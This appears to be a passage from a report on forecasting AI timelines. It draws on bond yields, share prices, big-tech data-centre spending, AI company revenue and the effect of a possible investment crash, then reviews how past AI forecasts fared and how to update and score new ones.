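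The lower rows of the table seem more realistic because high yields have good explanations other than AI. TipsWatch attributes most of the rise in 2026 to an inflation shock. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) notes that the nominal 30-year yield reached 5.27%, the highest since 2007. Real yields also depend on demand for safe assets and on government borrowing. Silicon Continent's *r without g* reports an estimate that ageing, inequality and slower growth increased Americans' demand for assets by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while supply rose by only 31%. That pushed rates down for decades, and heavy government borrowing may now be pushing them back up. Real yields were also high between 1998 and 2001, when 30-year TIPS yielded as much as 4.40%, although few people were trading them.

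The table also applies only to explosive growth or extinction. If AI had an even chance of raising growth from 2% to 5% after ten years, an extraordinary change by historical standards, the 30-year yield in the model would rise only from 3.00% to 3.85%. AGI that took a long time to affect living standards would raise yields even less, so yields are poor evidence about when AI will match people at cognitive work.

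### Whether traders would act on the question

The most common objection is that bond traders don't think about transformative AI at all, though they do think about AI. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, published in July 2026 by PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, found that long-term yields tended to fall around AI news. It concluded that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, and Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation. But all of them are discussing something like an ordinary productivity boom. People can debate that carefully for years without considering whether growth might reach 30%, and an event study of yields around AI news can't show that investors have considered it.

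A second objection is that traders who expected transformative AI couldn't make money from it. Prices become accurate because people profit from correcting them. These traders would correct prices by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them now in the hope of buying them back for less. But nobody could collect the profit if AI causes extinction, and if AI makes everyone enormously rich, the profit would be worth very little by the time growth arrives.

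The trade can still pay off earlier if other investors change their minds. In the worked example, if investors went from seeing no chance of explosive growth to seeing an even chance, the price of a 30-year bond would fall from 41 cents to 20. That would be a large enough profit to attract hedge funds. But if traders are right about 2036 and other investors don't agree until 2034, the traders may have to put up more cash each time yields fall in the meantime, and their clients may leave.

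Chow and colleagues suggested a simpler response, borrowing now at low rates and repaying from future wealth. This doesn't require anyone else to agree. But banks limit how much a household can borrow, so even a million people who were certain of short timelines might barely affect global interest rates.

Anyone who bet against long-term bonds in January 2023 has done well. A 30-year inflation-protected bond that made a single payment at the end, bought at a yield of 1.6%, would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation by August 2026. The trade's success is not evidence for short timelines, because yields rose for other reasons and fell around the AI releases.

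These objections are much stronger for distant dates than for near ones. A trader who expects explosive growth within five years doesn't have long to wait, and other investors should soon start to see signs of it. Similarly, British railway investors in the 1840s predicted dividends well one or two years ahead but badly five years ahead. The low implied chance of a jump by 2031 is therefore better evidence than the figure for 2036. It also conflicts more directly with forecasts of rapid transformation by the early 2030s, if those forecasts mean explosive growth and not just AI that matches human experts.

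## Inferring AI timelines from share prices and investment

Share prices contain more information about AI's expected profits than government bond prices do, because shares pay more when a company does well, while government bonds pay the same amount whoever profits from AI. But share prices also depend on which companies succeed and how much they can charge. Company spending on data centres is a third kind of evidence, which shows what managers believe strongly enough to risk money on, but not whether they are right.

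### Three unknowns in one price

If a company pays its owners an amount C next year, the payments then grow at rate g, and investors discount them at rate r, the company is worth C/(r − g). A value of $2 trillion fits payments that start at $100 billion and grow 3% a year, discounted at 8%, but it also fits the same starting payments growing 5% a year, discounted at 10%. We can't tell from the price alone how much growth investors expect, because we don't know what return they demand.

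Market power is another unknown. An AI company with a profit of $100 billion could be earning 10% on $1 trillion in sales or 40% on $250 billion. It might be worth $2 trillion because AI is about to do a large part of the world's work in a competitive market, or because it has a near-monopoly on a useful but limited product. AGI could even lower the share price of the company that builds it, if rivals copy it within months and cut their prices.

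Transformative growth would raise profits, but it would also raise the discount rate on shares, as it does on bonds. In one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, the two effects cancel exactly, so the total value of all shares is 49.5 times a year's consumption both without an AI boom and with the largest booms they consider. The exact cancellation depends on an assumption about how readily people shift spending between years. But the result shows that high share prices relative to profits aren't a reliable sign that investors expect explosive growth, and that low prices don't rule out that expectation.

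### Booms and crashes without irrational buyers

A crash in AI shares wouldn't prove that the buyers had been foolish. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, model a new technology that starts on a small scale, when nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. At first, a failure would hurt only the shareholders of a few small companies. Investors can spread that risk across many shares, so they don't demand a high return for it. Good early results raise expected profits and therefore share prices.

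More good results make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A later disappointment would then hurt everyone at once, and investors can't avoid that risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which lowers the price. As adoption approaches, this effect can outweigh the good news about profits, and share prices then fall because the technology is succeeding.

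Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of an economy that could adopt a new technology, and it did so in about 2% of them. In those histories, the ratio of the new companies' share prices to their capital rose and then fell by an average of 2.9 points over five years, and in one in 20 it fell by more than 7.8 points. Investors in the model never expect a fall, but historians see a pattern of boom and crash because they study the few technologies that succeeded.

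Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model and found that the crash depends on an odd assumption. In the main version, the economy can adopt the technology only on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the risk jumps. If the economy can instead adopt at any time, the risk builds up gradually and share prices keep rising. The ratio of prices to capital still falls, because investors expect unusually high productivity to return towards normal, but capital grows faster than the ratio shrinks. Pástor and Veronesi had reported the ratio for this version, but not the prices.

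The theory also predicts that prices will fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of dot-com companies fell along with their share prices. They also found that profitability and prices rose together between October 2022 and December 2025 at companies held by five large AI-focused funds. This version of the rational crash therefore has little support so far.

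Pástor and Veronesi proposed a simpler and more convincing version in 2006. Suppose a company will pay $1 next year, the discount rate is 10%, and growth will turn out to be 2%, 5% or 8%, with equal chances. The formula gives share values of $12.50, $20 and $50, so today a share is worth the average, $27.50. If investors then learn that growth will be 5%, the average they had expected, the price falls by 27%. It falls further if growth is 2%, and rises only if growth is 8%. Uncertainty raises the price because fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes, and the price usually drops when the uncertainty ends. An AI crash of this kind would mean investors had ruled out the most profitable futures, but it wouldn't show whether weak technology or strong competition was the reason.

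### What the investment implies if it breaks even

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these problems by starting from the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

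Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, because the five companies also build abroad and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices.

The argument assumes that the investment at least breaks even, meaning that the last dollar earns the return investors require, which Wachter and Wachter put at 15% a year after inflation. In their model, a company buys capital until an extra dollar's worth no longer earns that return. If its capital becomes twice as productive, the company can profitably own twice as much. We can therefore use the growth in capital to estimate the productivity growth that would justify it.

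They assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The companies then owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion. If productivity rose by a factor of m, that money has to cover a year of wear on the old capital, the growth from 620 to 620m, and three years of wear on the larger amount:

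2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m)

The solution is m ≈ 2.7. More than half of the spending only replaces equipment that wears out.

The answer depends on several guesses. The first and last results in the table are Wachter and Wachter's own, and the others come from changing one input in their formulas.

| Assumption | Implied rise in AI-sector productivity |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7-fold |
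| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
| Equipment lasts six years instead of four | 2.3-fold |
| The required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2-fold |
| Companies add most of the new capital near the end of the period | 3.4- to 5-fold |

The 2027 figure matters because it makes up 44% of the total, and none of the five companies has published a formal forecast for that year. The required return matters because a high share price lets a company raise money cheaply. The company may then build data centres it would have rejected when raising money cost more, even if AI has become no more productive. In this way, a bubble in share prices can look like a productivity boom.

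A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity has a much smaller effect on the whole economy, because the sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another boom of the same size.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | AI's share of output afterwards | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
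| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

In the moderate scenario, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to ordinary GDP growth. Jessica Wachter compares this to the information technology boom of the 1990s in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026). Even the singularity scenario adds only about 8 points a year, far below the 30% growth that economists use as a threshold when they look for signs of transformative AI in bond yields. Wachter and Wachter calculate that reaching Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" would take about three more booms.

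Wachter and Wachter derive only the moderate scenario from the investment data. They set the chances of further booms at 50% because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they defend the choice by pointing to the wide spread of existing AGI forecasts, including those on Metaculus. A forecaster who used the two larger scenarios to support a Metaculus date would be counting the same opinions twice.

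The estimate for the years after 2030 comes from share prices. The S&P 500's dividends were 1.06% of its price in May 2026. With a discount rate of about 8%, the formula for share prices gives long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year. Attributing all of that growth to AI booms gives a 4% chance of a boom each year. The chance would fall to about 3% if 2 percentage points of the growth were ordinary, or if the discount rate were 6%. The estimate therefore has all the weaknesses of inferring beliefs from a share price.

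### When companies invest too much

Wachter and Wachter say that their method reveals what managers believe, whether or not it is true. The telecommunications companies of the 1990s also spent their own money, and a similar calculation in 1999 would have implied a large rise in the productivity of fibre. Jessica Wachter replies that the cables eventually proved useful. That is somewhat reassuring about whether a technology will prove useful, but not about when, since companies whose network fills up ten years late still misjudged the timing of demand.

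Competition can cause overinvestment even if nobody is too optimistic about AI. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion to the winner and nothing to the others. If each puts its chance of winning at 40%, each can justify spending $400 billion, and together they spend $2 trillion. If they all correctly put it at 20%, they can still spend $1 trillion between them, and the four losers get nothing for their $800 billion. An outsider who assumed that every company's investment would pay off would greatly overestimate the value of the market.

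To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company, assuming it would be the only survivor. The implied productivity gains were 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the gain is large even then. But a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will also expect its data centres to earn more, so the test can't separate better technology from a bigger share of the market.

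Some biases run in the other direction. A company with a monopoly may build less than it could profitably use, to keep prices high. Cautious managers may also invest too little. And the model leaves out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI, so it probably understates the effect on GDP if the technology works. But the companies are clearly in a race, and none of these biases corrects for that.

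Supplier financing is harder to see in the accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how the companies that own data centres also own stakes in the companies that rent them. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and secured a claim on roughly 49% of its future profits. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud.

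Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and tells investors that demand is strong enough to justify another data centre. The developer used the chips, and the investment may turn out well. But no outside customer has paid for anything yet, and the cloud company's sales would fall if it stopped investing.

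This weakens the 2027 spending estimate in particular. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's $285 billion partly on commitments to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with five. OpenAI's growth forecast, OpenAI's contract with Amazon and Amazon's capital spending are therefore largely one piece of evidence. To find out how much of the demand is independent, a forecaster has to look at what customers outside the industry pay.

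### Revenue from outside customers

Companies usually report an annualised run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's was $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a pace equivalent to 85-fold a year. World GDP is about $120 trillion, roughly 2,500 times as much. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at that pace, it would equal world GDP in 21 months, in early 2028.

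Wiblin uses this to illustrate how extreme the trend is, not as a forecast. One reason the trend can't last is that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing only about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For revenue to grow 85-fold in a year, each dollar spent on computing would have to earn about 21 times as much at the end of the year as at the start.

OpenAI's reported revenue depends heavily on the accounting method. In September 2026, many outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion. In October, Axios corrected this to about $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70, the developer can report $100 (gross) or $70 (net). Anthropic reports such sales gross,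 so the OpenAI figure comparable to Anthropic's $47 billion in May is about $70 billion, not $50 billion.

In July, Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined revenue run rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, OpenAI's was still about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic's would therefore need to reach $150 billion to meet the forecast. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

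These sales are still good evidence that people find AI useful. Anthropic doesn't appear to be selling its models at a loss, since its gross margin on running them rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Demand has also outgrown the supply of chips. The price of a given amount of computing normally falls about 30% a year, but the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Supplier financing also explains less of Anthropic's growth than it once did. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Its customers were already paying more than that in May, although cloud partners keep some of the money.

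Revenue is less reassuring when compared with investment. Wiblin estimates that the industry's capital spending of around $600 billion in 2026 would need to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return, because chips don't last long. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about a fifth of that, counting both companies' sales gross. The true shortfall is smaller, since Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising, and cloud companies rent chips to many other customers. But as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, the big cloud companies don't publish separate figures for AI, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall precisely. They offer a more optimistic rough estimate that, at current prices and usage, sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the spending on building them.

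Revenue is also far below the level at which AI would transform living standards. The two companies' sales are about 0.1% of world GDP, and would have to double almost seven times to reach 10%. A forecaster can use revenue growth to judge whether AI is becoming more useful, but needs a separate argument for how many of those doublings will happen.

### How a crash could slow AI progress

The forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* distinguishes two ways that falling share prices can affect a timeline. A crash might be evidence that investors have learned something discouraging about AI. It could also delay AGI by leaving developers with less money for chips, even if the technology is sound. That delay matters even to a forecaster who thinks investors know nothing about AGI.

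The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. Some companies are also borrowing to build. Oracle, for example, announced a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for the next year's construction.

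For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose that the time horizon doubles every four months while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and that all progress scales with computing power. If a crash cuts that growth to 1.5-fold a year, the new doubling time is

4 months × ln 2.5/ln 1.5 = 4 × 0.916/0.405 ≈ 9 months

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month would then take about two and a half years instead of 14 months.

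Growth could slow this much if chip purchases merely stopped rising. If chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, the past year's sales make up 60% of the computing power in use. If companies then bought the same amount in each of the next two years, the total would grow 1.6-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the second, even if no chips wore out. Spending could also fall without anyone having made a mistake. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, where the investment breaks even, capital spending eventually falls to $441 billion a year, about 60% below their estimate for 2027.

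The result also depends on which of Epoch AI's measures of computing power we use, because they grow at very different rates. The last column shows the result for each measure, again assuming that growth falls to 1.5-fold.

| Measure | Recent growth per year | New doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
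| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 11 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 14 months |
| Computing power used to train leading models | 5-fold | 16 months |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because leading developers have taken a larger share of the chips and run them for longer. They can't increase their share forever, so growth in training compute may slow even without a crash.

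The assumption that all progress scales with computing power has some support. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that developers need computing power both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model,

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + a) × growth of computing power

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training uses 1% more computing power, and a is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experiments use 1% more computing power. If both are constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the horizon. If the model also includes human researchers, the growth of the horizon falls by about 45% instead.

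They estimated e from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The estimate was about 0.45, so ten times as much computing power makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single value fitted both families well, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts from September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower growth continues. Compared with the simple trend, this delays a one-month time horizon by four years at 50% reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in their data is real, the delays are longer still.

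Recent history fits the model less well. The time horizon and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, so we can't tell from that record how a change in one's growth would affect the other. Growth in chip sales did slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity they added grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year afterwards. If progress simply followed computing power, it should have slowed too, but the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four. Delays could explain part of this, since developers were still putting chips from 2023 to use in 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models are another likely reason, and a similar improvement in methods could soften a future slowdown.

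*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead ties the pace of progress to the amount of computing power used for research, not to how fast that amount grows. Quadrupling the computing power doubles the pace, so halving it would cut the pace by 29%. If computing power stopped growing, progress would stop in Whitfill and colleagues' model but continue at its current pace in this one, or even speed up as better AI systems helped with the research. The 29% follows from an assumed value, not a measurement, but the contrast between the two models shows how little anyone knows about the size of the effect.

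METR's researchers took a middle position in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, and more work on algorithms to partly offset the slowdown. They also thought that AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is close to where leading models were by mid-2026. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that such automation speeds up progress without more chips, so the delays they project are too long if it does.

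A crash would also leave the existing chips in place. Cloud companies with idle data centres would probably cut their prices, and a developer with some money left could then afford more computing power. Unused fibre became cheap in much the same way after the dot-com crash. Chips lose their value sooner than cables, so the benefit wouldn't last as long. However, Wiblin reports that many AI chips are still in full use after six to eight years.

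The length of a slump therefore matters more than the size of the initial fall. One guess, in the LessWrong comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is that a burst bubble might leave the computing power available for models in 2031 at as little as a third of what it would otherwise be. If all progress scales with computing power and growth then returns to 2.5-fold a year, a threefold shortfall would set AI back about 14 months, the time computing power takes to triple at that rate. The delays in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast are longer, at four to seven years, because growth in that forecast never recovers.

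## Combining the evidence and scoring the forecast

After looking at capability, opinion and prices separately, a forecaster has to combine them into one set of probabilities and then test those probabilities. Past forecasts of AI help with both steps. People have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but since 2022 most of the large errors have been underestimates.

### How past forecasts fared

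In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have known outcomes. On the four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The same people greatly overestimated climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

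*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's regular panel of 339 experts, who make precise forecasts every month. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many of the panel's forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, and these economic effects are more direct evidence about transformative AI than a benchmark score is.

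The table includes some of these forecasts, along with others from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament: 8.6% (specialists), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
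| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026: 3.4 hours | Passed by 8 May 2026 | Too slow |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025: $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
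| AI is smarter than any human | Elon Musk: by the end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete | Geoffrey Hinton: by 2021 | Did not happen | Too fast |

The mathematics forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and it was wrong by about 28 years. Another weakness of large surveys is that their results depend on how the questions are worded and how the answers are analysed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But when they asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do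 every job, so much of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then pool the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

Company leaders have usually erred the other way. Four of the five settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger set dates that were too early, including Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this isn't a representative sample. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

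*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was also somewhat early. In early 2026 its writers estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in August they raised this to between 70% and 90%. They predicted revenue and computing power fairly well and coding scores less well, and they wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one by mid-2026. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories raises the early-2026 figure from about 65% to 75%, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. *AI 2027* gave 2027 only as the most likely year, so some lag is not surprising.

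Claims that AI has "hit a wall", which were common in late 2024, have mostly been wrong. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* made the idea testable by describing two scenarios. In the slow one, larger models add little and agents keep disappointing. In the fast one, scores on tests like FrontierMath rise sharply, investment keeps multiplying and agents become widely useful in 2026. Events since have mostly followed the fast scenario. The pessimists were partly right, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, but capabilities kept improving by other routes. People made the claim again after GPT-5's release in August 2025, and progress again continued. The remaining open question from the slow scenario is whether gains will stay concentrated in tasks with clear right answers, which nobody has measured well enough to settle.

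### Trends, experts and markets

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to continue the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend rule. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favored the simple rules.

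For AI since 2024, extrapolating the trend would have worked well if the forecaster had chosen the right trend. Todd says that in early 2025 he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster recent one, and the faster one continued. He also underrated gains at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step on the S-shaped curve as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Trends are much less useful for forecasting things AI can't do yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come towards human ability over the previous 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more. Erdil prefers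 to start from how hard a task is for a human brain, and so puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more. His method allows for surprises, but it depends on guesses about how much computing it takes to discover a good learning algorithm, which span many orders of magnitude.

Forecasts inferred from market prices have no comparable track record. The clearest ones concern explosive growth by 2031 or later, so they can't be checked yet. Bond investors who bet on higher yields in 2023 made money, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Until some of these forecasts can be scored, prices are best used as a check on the most extreme forecasts.

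### When the curve sets the date

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, partly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon. It assigned a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Titotal argued that the data gave little support to this assumption, that the model's choice of curve was arbitrary, and that several other curves would fit the past data equally well.

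Suppose the next doubling of the horizon will take four months. If every doubling takes four months, n doublings take 4n months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, which never exceeds 40.

| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 12 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 21 months |
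| 100 working years | 54 months | 30 months |
| Any length at all | Never | Within 40 months |

The two curves are hard to distinguish using past data. The three most recent doublings would have taken 12 months on the first curve and 15 on the second, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers more than three doublings. So for a distant milestone, whether the forecast date is early or late depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

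Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical results, and he paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended acceleration on conceptual grounds, arguing that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, since a system that can manage a century of work has few new skills left to learn. He also argued that forecasters can't avoid intuitive guesses when there is no data on important factors. Without built-in acceleration, he said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%.

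Both sides have a point. A forecaster has to choose some curve, and a constant doubling time is an assumption too. But readers should see the date under each curve and the probability the forecaster gives to that curve. The faulty graph also affected the scoring. By early 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, which would make the forecast a success, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph, which would make it a clear miss.

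By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that the disagreement over the curve could produce vastly different predictions. The team added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team said unconscious bias might have influenced its choices.

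Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied AI itself had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They now all expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that there are many sceptics. If METR is right, however, the three methods shared an error in August that their agreement did not reveal.

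### Updating on new evidence

The first step is to write down rival hypotheses, and the second is to record what each one predicts before the result arrives. This stops forecasters from deciding afterwards that their theory implied whatever happened. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this method by asking eight AI experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical test results.

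Suppose a forecaster considers three possible rates of progress on the ECI and asks whether the best score will rise by at least 10 points in the next six months. The probabilities here are invented.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a 10-point rise | Probability if it happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress nearly stalls | 20% | 2% | 1% | 29% |
| Old pace (14 points a year) | 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
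| Double pace (28 points a year) | 30% | 75% | 68% | 11% |

Each entry in the fourth column is the second column times the third, divided by the total, so the double pace gets 0.3 × 0.75/0.329, or 68%. The likelihood ratio is the ratio between two entries in the third column, so a 10-point rise favours the double pace over the old one by 0.75/0.20, or 3.75 to 1. The last column matters as much as the fourth, because anyone who would shorten their timeline after a large rise has to lengthen it if the rise doesn't come.

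Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that the list of hypotheses used in this method may not include the true one. Few people listed language models among the likely routes to advanced AI before they appeared. A forecaster can keep some probability for "none of these", and should raise that probability when a result is surprising under every listed hypothesis. METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project in this way.

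When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose ten reports each favour faster progress by 1.5 to 1, about as much as the executive's optimistic statement in the earlier example. If the reports are independent, they turn even odds into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if their errors are correlated at 0.6, the formula for independent sources makes the ten equivalent to only 10/6.4, or about 1.56, independent reports. The odds are then 1.5^1.56, or about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65%.

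This discount is a rule of thumb. It is exact if the reports are equally noisy readings of the same quantity, with normally distributed errors and the same correlation between every pair, but real reports never meet these conditions exactly. The correlation is also usually a guess. At 0.3 the odds would be 3.0 to 1, and at 0.8 they would be 1.6 to 1. All of these odds are far below the 58 to 1 you would get without the discount, so even a rough discount is much better than none.

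The same evidence can also affect near and distant dates differently. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025 made full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely. The analysis found the evidence about 2033 more mixed. Steady growth in time horizons gave some reason to trust the trend and expect automation by then, but not enough to outweigh the lack of faster progress.

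### Scoring before transformative AI arrives

Forecasters can't yet score a forecast about the 2030s, but they can score many smaller ones. Good questions have an answer within a year or so, name the exact test and date, and concern an outcome that is more likely under some of the rival hypotheses than others. Each prediction also needs a probability. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its yearly predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record would be poor if everyone had expected the events, but excellent if each had seemed to have a 10% chance.

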